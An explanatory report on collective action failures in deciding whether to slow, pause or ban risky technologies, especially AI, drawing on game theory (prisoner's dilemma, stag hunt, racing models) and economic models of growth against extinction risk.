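# Why humanity may fail to agree when to slow or stop a useful but risky technology

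## The decision and the ways it can fail

Some technologies, such as coal power, antibiotics and artificial intelligence (AI), are both useful and dangerous, and the danger grows as people use them more or develop them further. At some point, further use or development is no longer worth the risk, even though the technology still benefits those who use it. Deciding when to slow down, and by how much, usually falls to many firms and governments, each with its own reasons to continue. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have long studied how a group can reach a decision that most of its members would reject.

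In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014), the risk researcher Seth Baum describes the extreme version of this choice, which he calls a "great downside dilemma". Civilization must decide whether to take a risk that greatly improves the human condition if it succeeds and may end civilization if it fails. One of his cases is the first atomic test, in 1945. Some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they thought the chance exceptionally small, and the test went ahead. Holding back can also do harm, as with spraying particles into the stratosphere, which could cool a warming planet. If a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying, temperatures would shoot back up, but without the particles, people live with the warming. Baum also asks whether to launch an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone if humanity otherwise has a 60%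 chance of dying out from some other cause.

Deciding how far to go is hard even for a lone decision-maker. In Baum's dilemma, the choice falls to "human civilization", which has no single body that makes such choices.

The options also differ more than the phrase "slowing down" suggests. A slowdown means developing or spreading the technology more slowly, a pause halts its advance for a time, a phase-out withdraws it from use, and a ban rules it out permanently. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that prohibition is easy to write into law but temperance, which falls in the middle of this range, is hard. His example of legislated temperance was the parking meter, which lets drivers stay as long as they like but charges them more for staying longer. A pause also needs terms that a ban does not. The AI company Anthropic, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully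 Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), observed that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates."

A ban has to last, and in *AI Survival Stories* the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider bans that would protect humanity from advanced AI for thousands of years. The mildest would allow roughly the present systems and forbid research into stronger ones, though the line between the two is fuzzy. A harsher ban would cover all machine learning (programs that learn from data), and the harshest would outlaw artificial computation itself. The harsher the ban, the clearer it is what is forbidden, but the more people have to give up.

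### What counts as a collective action failure

A collective action failure occurs when several parties, each acting for its own reasons, end up with an outcome that is worse for them than one they could have reached together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), Garrett Cullity uses "collective action problem" more narrowly, only for cases in which the parties see their interests as conflicting. He separates these from coordination problems, in which the parties only lack information, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral but go to different cathedrals. The wider definition suits this report because a slowdown can fail in either way.

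A rough test for this kind of failure is whether the parties, knowing only what they knew at the time, would have signed a binding deal to act differently. A disaster alone does not prove such a failure, since parties who weighed a small risk fairly, took it together and lost were unlucky. A refusal to slow down does not prove it either, since some governments may honestly believe that the danger is remote. A company that misreads its own safety tests, and would have misread them even without rivals, has simply made a mistake. Real cases mix bad luck, sincere belief and error with this kind of failure. Cullity allows that people can end up in a collective action problem because they wrongly believe that holding back is against their interest.

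The test also leaves out some very bad outcomes. Cullity notes that old and rich people alive today pass most of the harm from their emissions on to people who are younger, poorer or not yet born. As individuals, they are no worse off for this, so they would gain nothing from an agreement among themselves. Cullity concludes that, at the level of individuals, climate change is worse than a collective action problem. The same would hold for any technology whose harm falls mainly on people who have no say in the decision.

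A failure of collective action can also stop a technology too soon. Suppose two neighbouring countries would each gain 2 if either of them finished the trials of a promising technology, which would cost 3. Together they would gain 4, more than the trials cost, but a country that paid alone would lose 1, so each waits for the other and the work stops. Hardin made a related point about reform when he wrote that "we can never do nothing". He meant that leaving things as they are is also a course of action, and that people should compare its disadvantages with those of the alternative.

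### Two games

Both kinds of failure begin with an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the person who acts. Hardin's example is a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps nearly all the proceeds (+1 in Hardin's notation), but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore gains by adding another animal, and they keep adding them until the pasture is ruined.

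Two developers of a risky technology, A and B, can face the same problem as the herdsmen. In this example, a developer that continues gains 3 but creates a risk that harms each developer by 2. The total harm of 4 exceeds the gain, but the rival bears half of it. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A continues** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

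If B restrains, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by restraining. If B continues, A gets −1 by continuing and −2 by restraining. A therefore continues whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and does the same, so both get −1 when they could have had 0 by both restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is for both to continue, meaning that this is the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

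The developers lack enforcement. Trust does not help, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise to stop still gains 1 by continuing. Any penalty larger than 1 would make stopping the better choice, and a charge of 2 would equal the harm each developer does to the other by continuing. Both would vote for such a charge, although it binds them both. Hardin had this in mind when he recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". His everyday example was tax, which people grumble about but accept because a voluntary tax would favour those without a conscience.

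Suppose instead that developers continue mainly to keep up with a rival, so that continuing is worth 3 when the rival also continues and only 1 when the rival stops. With the other values unchanged, a developer that continues alone ends with 1 − 2 = −1.

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **A continues** | −1, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In one equilibrium both sides restrain, and in the other both continue, because each prefers to do what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Continuing gives A a payoff of −1 whatever B does, and restraining gives −2 × (1 − *p*) on average, so restraining is better when *p* is above one half. If restraining while B continues gave A −10 instead of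 −2, A would need to be more than 90% sure that B would restrain.

Players of a stag hunt need assurance, such as inspections or visible steps that are hard to reverse. Punishment is unnecessary because nobody who trusts the other side to cooperate wants to cheat.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead reports that in 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in a stag hunt would say this sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by saying it if the statement persuaded its rivals to stop first.

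### Larger groups

More than two parties usually have a say over a technology, which makes agreement harder. David Hume, whom Cullity quotes, observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, but that a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

The economist Mancur Olson turned this observation into a theory. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) disputes the assumption that groups with common interests usually try to further them. His economics dictionary entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), explains the effect of size. In a group of ten identical members, each receives a tenth of the benefit of anything it does for the group, and in a group of a million, each receives a millionth. If an effort costs a member 3 and brings the whole group 20, a member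 of a pair receives 10 and has good reason to make the effort, but a member of a group of ten receives only 2, which is less than the cost. Olson argues that large groups organise only when they can offer selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties for individuals that depend on whether they did their share. One of his examples is a union that makes membership a condition of employment.

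Olson's theory also predicts which groups will have political influence. Producers form associations and lobby because they are few and each has much at stake. Consumers are many and have little at stake individually, and most consumers in every major country belong to no organisation that works mainly for them. The makers of a risky technology resemble producers and the people exposed to its risk resemble consumers, so political decisions tend to let the technology go too far. Politics can instead hold a technology back too much when an old industry with few firms wants to keep out a new rival whose benefits would be spread thinly over millions of buyers.

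The sociologist Pamela Oliver disputes Olson's claim that larger groups are less likely to act in their common interest. She points out that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and the empirical research she cites fits her view better than Olson's. Her objection is strong when a group has to raise money or volunteers, because a committed minority may be enough. It is weaker when the members have to hold back from doing something, because restraint by nine developers may achieve little if the tenth carries on.

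On that reading, a technology with only a few leading developers should be among the easier cases, because Olson expected small groups to bargain and reach agreement in time. But his standard example of such success is firms colluding to raise prices. A small group that can agree serves the interest its members share, which may or may not include the public's interest in safety.

Hardin's pasture describes what people do less accurately than Olson's arithmetic does. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying users of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems who made their own rules. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, concludes that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable". One comparison covers the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Russia and China had put herders into state-owned collectives with permanent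 settlements, and China later divided the land among households. Mongolia let herders keep their group property and seasonal movements. About three quarters of the Russian pasture had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the Mongolian. The three areas may differ in other ways, but the comparison counts against the idea that only the state or private owners can protect a shared resource. Hardin later narrowed his own claim, writing in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin.

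Part of the explanation is that people differ in their willingness to cooperate. Ostrom and colleagues describe some users who never cooperate, some who will cooperate once assured that others will not exploit them, some who cooperate first in the hope that others will reciprocate, and perhaps a few real altruists. Cooperation can take hold and grow if users who never cooperate are not too common at the start. Users also do better when they can easily monitor one another, know the state of the resource and depend on it for their living.

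Those conditions are harder to meet for the whole world. Ostrom and colleagues list the obstacles: billions of people instead of a village, diverging interests between rich and poor countries, and change so fast that past lessons stop applying. International rules rest on voluntary treaties, so a government can hold out for special privileges before joining. A village that ruined its pasture could once move elsewhere, but the whole world has nowhere else to go if an experiment fails. Most of these obstacles also apply to governing a powerful new technology.

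### Three obstacles to a ban on advanced AI

Cappelen and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a ban on research that would make AI systems more capable. They name three obstacles, one of which is that the world does not agree that such systems threaten human survival. They cite a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that states had forced industries to serve their aims in the world wars because people understood that there was an emergency. About AI he said, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." Large accidents might convince people that there is one.

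People may also fail to slow or stop AI because continuing is tempting. AI has lucrative uses, engineers enjoy building stronger systems, and the more deeply people work AI into their lives and economies, the harder they will find it to refuse the next version.

The remaining obstacle is the race between developers, which would persist even if everyone accepted that the danger was too great. The developer that succeeds could gain vast rewards, while the risk falls on everyone. A developer that stops gives up its chance at those rewards but still faces the risk from its rivals.

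Only the race is a collective action failure in the strict sense. People may fail to reach consensus because they honestly disagree, and a developer with no competitors would still face temptation. Better evidence of danger would weaken both of those obstacles but might not affect the race. By June 2026 Anthropic was saying publicly that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI. According to Felstead, the company added that stopping alone would mainly change who was in front.

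## How far a single decision-maker would go

To judge whether rivalry makes developers go too far, economists compare them with an imagined single decision-maker, called a social planner, who understands the risks, counts everyone's gains and losses and has no competitors. The planner usually accepts some risk, since a useful technology can be worth it. If firms and governments go well past the point where the planner would stop, the cause may be a collective action failure, a mistake or an honest disagreement.

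### An example in small steps

Suppose that each further step in developing a technology adds 1 unit of benefit but carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that destroys all the benefits so far and causes a further loss, *D*. A planner who has gained *h* units can stop and keep them. Taking another step would leave the planner with *h* + 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −*D* in the remaining case, for an average of 0.999(*h* + 1) − 0.001*D*. This average exceeds *h* as long as *h* is below 999 − *D*.

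If *D* is 900, the planner stops after 99 steps. The chance of disaster is the same at every step, but the planner has more to lose each time. After 99 steps, a 99.9% chance of gaining 1 exactly balances a 0.1% chance of losing 999 (the 99 units gained so far plus *D*). Over those 99 steps, the planner accepts a total chance of disaster of 1 − 0.999⁹⁹, or about 9%. If *D* were 999 or more, the planner would not take the first step.

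Now suppose a company makes the decision. It receives all the benefits but bears only a tenth of *D*, perhaps because it would never have to compensate most of the victims. For the company, the further loss is only 90, so it stops after 909 steps, when the total risk is about 60%. The last column of the table gives the average result for everyone, including the company.

| Share of *D* the actor bears | Steps taken | Total risk | Average result for everyone |
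|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99 | 9% | +5 |
| Half | 549 | 42% | −63 |
| A tenth | 909 | 60% | −171 |
| None | 999 | 63% | −201 |

A company that bears a tenth of *D* gains 312 on average from a plan that leaves the world as a whole 171 worse off. Even an actor that bears none of *D* stops eventually, because a disaster would destroy its own benefits too.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The example treats every unit of benefit as equally valuable, but extra income matters less to people who already have plenty. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), builds this into a model in which AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, while each year of using it carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. Another year of AI makes everyone richer by a fraction *g* but puts everyone's life at risk with probability *δ*. The planner therefore goes on until

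*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life to someone with consumption *c*, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Jones then supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, with a 1% risk of extinction each year. That makes *g*/*δ* equal to 10. The planner should use AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption instead of six.

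How long that takes depends on how quickly the returns to consumption diminish, which Jones represents with the parameter γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a limit as consumption grows.

| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
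| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

For the same technology and danger, the planner might accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction or a 1 in 50 chance, depending on how much people value further riches. The answer is just as sensitive to the danger. If the risk is 2% a year, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, and the planner never uses AI at all. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the results show what the decision depends on and are not forecasts.

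In a second version of the model, the planner takes the whole risk at once, when adopting the technology. With γ at 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Longer lives make much more difference because extra years do not lose value as extra consumption does, and because a person weighs them directly against the chance of dying.

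Jones points out that poor people would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards. Two people who agree on how dangerous a technology is could therefore want to stop it at different points, and a planner has to average their preferences.

### Going slowly in order to learn

Jones's planner knows the size of the risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a planner who does not know whether the technology is dangerous but can find out by waiting. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of having seriously harmful uses, which would come to light after 20 years on average. Every sector using it would then suffer damage, and half of those sectors could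 not switch back.

Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the chance that one is coming. On these figures, the estimate falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one. The sectors with the least potential for damage adopt the technology first, and the others follow as the estimate falls. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure the technology is safe.

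Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. When the old technology's productivity grows by 2% a year and the new one's by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. When the new one's grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. One reason is that the potential damage grows along with the technology's productivity. The other is that faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of it, while a disaster could leave sectors stuck with the damage permanently.

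This result holds only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth means adoption should be faster, though still gradual. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if people learn mainly through use, letting a few sectors try the technology early could be better.

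Private firms in the model bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to use it. A tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, would correct both problems, but the government would need to know a great deal about each sector. A single tax rate for all sectors would slow adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

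### The argument for speed

Both models assume that a world without the new technology is free of catastrophic risk. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner drop this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) and conclude that concern for humanity's survival is usually a reason to speed up technological progress in general.

The argument starts with "state risk", the danger of living at a given level of technology, such as the current danger from nuclear weapons. Each level has a hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The total risk from a level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, so a civilization runs less risk overall if it moves through the dangerous levels faster, and stopping at one of them is the worst choice. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37%,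 and for 5,000 years it is below 1%. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard rate for a while, but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Moving faster helps only if later levels of technology are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect them to be because, as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, which is also why Jones's planner stops. Richer people therefore spend more on safety. Under the best policy, the hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls. In their model, this gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If γ is 1 or less, people keep preferring consumption so strongly that a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

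The benefit of speed is modest in the paper's simulation. If the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would avoid ten years of exposure and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Speed has a different effect on "transition risk", which comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. In the step-by-step example, each step carries a 0.1% risk at any speed, so hurrying doesn't change the total risk, but stopping removes the risk of all later steps. If taking two steps at once is more dangerous than taking them in turn, slowing down makes people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous. They argue that good policy can make speed the safer choice, because some safety measures, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, protect against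 many experiments at the same time.

Their conclusion is about speeding up all technologies together, including those that improve safety. In one of their examples, a dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. Pacing is meant to prevent this by letting the most advanced systems develop only as fast as safety measures improve.

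They also assume that governments choose the best safety policy, and they write that slowing down can reduce total risk only if policy fails badly and for a long time. A lasting collective action failure could meet that condition. The argument therefore gives a planner reason not to slow everything down, but it gives less guidance for a world of rivals who each spend too little on safety.

Stopping a technology also has more ordinary drawbacks. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the belief that freezing a technology also freezes society. It cites the movement against nuclear power. Demand for energy kept growing, so where campaigners delayed nuclear plants, coal use increased. Similarly, halting AI research would not remove existing systems, which could still spread disinformation and replace workers. The essay claims only that stopping has risks of its own, not that it is always the more dangerous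 choice.

### What waiting costs the living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the harm of delay in years of life lost. He thinks developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, which a superintelligence might learn to cure.

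In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average, and a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400, the average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people would live another 1,400 × (1 − *x*) years on average. That is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

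Bostrom does not recommend a launch at 97% risk, because developers might be able to wait and make the system safer. A person with 40 years left on average has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying during each year of delay. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worth that chance of dying until the risk has fallen to about 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait in this case as about 8 months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If research halves the risk every year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 3%, which takes less than five years even from a starting risk of 99%. Very slow progress can also shorten the wait, because waiting then hardly improves safety.

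Later versions of the model assume that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study the system itself. The best plan is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause there for a few months or years, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on their results. The case for pausing late instead of early relies on this assumed burst of safety progress. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

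The best launch date varies from person to person. Old and ill people have less time to wait, and people with hard lives have less to lose, so Bostrom expects both groups to prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people do.

All these calculations count only people alive now. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem and that people will quote it as an argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he does not think counting only people alive now is the correct moral view overall, but that it may be one part of a better one.

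### Now, later or never

Much of the gap between the cautious and bold figures comes from which alternatives to launching now each calculation allows. Bostrom's acceptable risk of 97% assumes a choice between launching now and never launching. If the planner can wait while safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the acceptable risk at launch falls to 19%, and if research halves the risk each year, it falls to 3%. Jones's second model also assumes a choice between now and never, though he notes that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer reduce the danger. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause to Jones's model, and its corrected results, published in August 2025, include cases in which some pause is better than none.

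The other large difference is in whose lives count and whether AI would lengthen them. The next table shows the largest one-time risk Jones's planner would accept in return for infinite consumption when γ is 2.

| | Lives stay at 100 years | Lives lengthen to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary weight on the future** | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| **Greater weight on the future** | 3.1% | 91.2% |

If AI brings only wealth, a planner who cares more about the future will accept less risk, because extinction would destroy that future. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the planner's discount rate does. If AI also lengthens lives, caring more about the future makes the planner accept more risk, because every later generation would live longer too.

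The 91.2% figure needs care because it depends on a large drop in the planner's effective discount rate, from 0.55% a year without AI to 0.05% with it, since people die less often. A constant benefit that lasts forever is worth eleven times as much at the lower rate, so the planner will accept a very high risk to get it. The calculation also assumes that people would never live longer without this gamble. If other medical advances could lengthen lives, or a safer AI could do so a few decades later, the planner would have much less reason to take the risk.

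### Whether there is any failure to correct

Another objection accepts the planner's calculation but denies that developers acting separately would act very differently. Nate Sharpe, by contrast, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), describes the push to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches the best people at almost everything, as a coordination problem. Everyone may privately think that racing ahead is madness, he writes, but nobody wants to be the one urging caution while others press on.

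Matthew Barnett, replying to Sharpe's essay, argued that AI development is not a tragedy of the commons, because developers already face much of the same trade-off as society. A factory can send its waste downstream, but a developer whose AI kills everyone dies too. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and medical breakthroughs, would also spread well beyond the company that produced them. In his view, developers push ahead because they judge the benefits and dangers differently from their critics, which makes the dispute "epistemic, not game-theoretic".

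The step-by-step example supports the logic of this argument. A company that receives a tenth of the benefits and bears a tenth of *D* stops after 99 steps, as the planner does. For the same reason, the stopping rule in Jones's model does not depend on population size, since everyone shares both the growth and the danger.

The two shares have to match, however. If the company receives half the benefits and still bears a tenth of *D*, it continues for 819 steps. The leading developer of a powerful technology could gain far more than an equal share of the profits and influence. Many harms are also less evenly spread than extinction. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example of disinformation, a platform's owners can profit while the rest of society bears most of the damage.

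The risk of extinction does not fully align the interests of selfish people with those of humanity, because selfish people lose only the rest of their own lives. The essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. Bostrom's figures suggest the same, since someone who cares only about living longer might accept a risk that a planner who counts future generations would find far too high. This gap is not strictly a collective action failure, and neither is the harm that today's emissions do to future generations.

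If it was sincere, Anthropic's 2026 statement about slowing down if its rivals did is also evidence against Barnett's argument, because it implies that the company's preferred pace depends on what others do. His argument is strongest when a developer's choice determines the whole risk, and weaker when rivals would create most of the danger anyway.

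## Why rivals race when both would prefer to stop

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that it would let a rival win. On this view, each developer does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher who writes as Ikaxas, disputes this. In its model, the kind of game developers are in depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be compared with the prize for winning.

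### Race or pause

Two rivals each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The winner of a race gains *W*, and the other side loses *W* because the winner uses its AI to take that much from it. But with probability *p*, the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides lose *D* in the resulting disaster. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if both pause, nothing changes. The table shows one side's average payoffs.

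| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| **Race** | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −*pD* |

When both race, *W* drops out because the equal chances of gaining it and losing it cancel.

Against a rival that races, racing is better by (1 − *p*)*W*. A side that pauses faces the same chance of disaster and is certain to lose if no disaster happens. Against a rival that pauses, racing is better only if (1 − *p*)*W* exceeds *pD*, which means

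*p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Below this crossover the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a stag hunt.

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is a 10% risk. The next table sets *W* at 10 and *D* at 90 and compares a risk below 10% with one above it.

| Chance of disaster | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 |
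| **20%** | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 |

At 20%, a side that races alone can expect to lose 10, so it has no reason to break a joint pause. The crossover falls to 1% if *D* is 99 times *W* and rises to 50% if the two are equal. Ikaxas considers a factor of nine conservative, because a disaster would end human control of the future and probably kill everyone.

Some models of the same race reach the opposite result because they value disaster differently. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. This payoff doesn't account for disaster, so pausing alone always lowers it, however dangerous the technology is. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), written for the research organisation RAND, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would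 grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other.

### How firm the crossover is

The result depends most on the ratio of *D* to *W*, which nobody can measure. One reader of the post pointed out that the winner might gain resources far beyond the Earth, and that a leader who expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as a way to survive. Either consideration brings *W* closer to *D* and moves the crossover towards 50%. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), however, argues that supporters of racing overestimate the private benefits of winning and underestimate the risks.

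The crossover also depends on the value of a joint pause, which is zero in the model. Bostrom's calculations, however, include the deaths of people waiting for better medicine. If each side lost half of *W* in a joint pause, the crossover would rise from 10% to 15%.

How bad it is to lose does not affect the crossover, since a side that races alone cannot lose to its rival. But if losing is less bad than winning is good, perhaps because the rival shares most of the loser's values, then both sides prefer racing together to pausing together when the risk is very low, so their race is not a collective action failure.

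The model also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that *W* is 10, *D* is 90, and a lone racer runs a 5% risk, but competition raises it to 20%. Racing against a rival then has an expected payoff of −18, while letting the rival win has one of −14. Each side would like to race alone but would rather give way than race against a determined opponent. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

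Finally, each side in this model chooses only once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that watch each other and adjust their speed over time.

### Why a stag hunt can still end in a race

Being above the crossover makes a joint pause possible but does not bring it about. Let *q* be the probability that the rival will pause. Setting the average payoffs of the two choices equal shows that pausing is better when

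*q* > (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*).

Suppose the loss from a disaster (*D*) is nine times the gain from winning the race (*W*). If the risk of disaster is 12%, stopping makes sense for one side only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will stop too. If the risk is 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. If the risk is just above 10%, it must be almost certain.

Laboratory players often fail to reach the better outcome of a stag hunt. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021) combined eight earlier experiments with a new one in *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*. They found that players cooperated more often when cooperation was "risk dominant", meaning that it was the better choice against a partner equally likely to cooperate or not, but that risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. In the race above, pausing is risk dominant once *p* exceeds 18%.

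Doubt about a rival's motives can lead two governments to arm even when both would prefer not to. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that would almost certainly both prefer not to arm. Each knows its own preferences but thinks there is a tiny chance that the other would arm in any case. That tiny chance is enough to make a government arm if it was nearly indifferent between arming and not arming. A slightly more trusting government, knowing this, sees a somewhat larger chance of facing an armed rival and arms too. This reasoning can continue until both governments are certain to arm, even if neither is aggressive, but only if governments' possible payoffs vary enough for each step to lead to the next.

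An AI developer might fear that its rival puts the chance of disaster below the crossover or values victory unusually highly. The developer might therefore race even though both want to pause.

Talking can help even when nobody can enforce a promise. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, messages can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero if truly aggressive governments are rare enough. But the game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk would do much in a stag hunt, because a side that plans to race also wants its rival to pause and will make the same promises as an honest one. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested his argument in the laboratory. Communication moved players towards the better outcome, but agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate regardless of what it did itself, as both sides of an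 AI race do.

### How carefully each team races

A developer that races can still decide how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analysed that decision and became the starting point for later models of AI races. In its model, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

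A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

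*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower the safety level. With five teams and μ at 2, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%.

Knowledge tends to increase the danger. The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% |
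| **Its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% |

When all the rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader can be exactly as careful as its lead allows. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that did not know how close its rival was might have taken more care.

Both patterns have exceptions. Adding teams reduces the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. When μ, which measures how much skill matters, is 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When enmity and μ are both low, teams knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than teams knowing only their own.

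The finding about knowledge complicates any attempt to get rivals in a stag hunt to pause together. Each side needs to see that the other has stopped, but an inspection that confirms this may also reveal how close the other is to winning.

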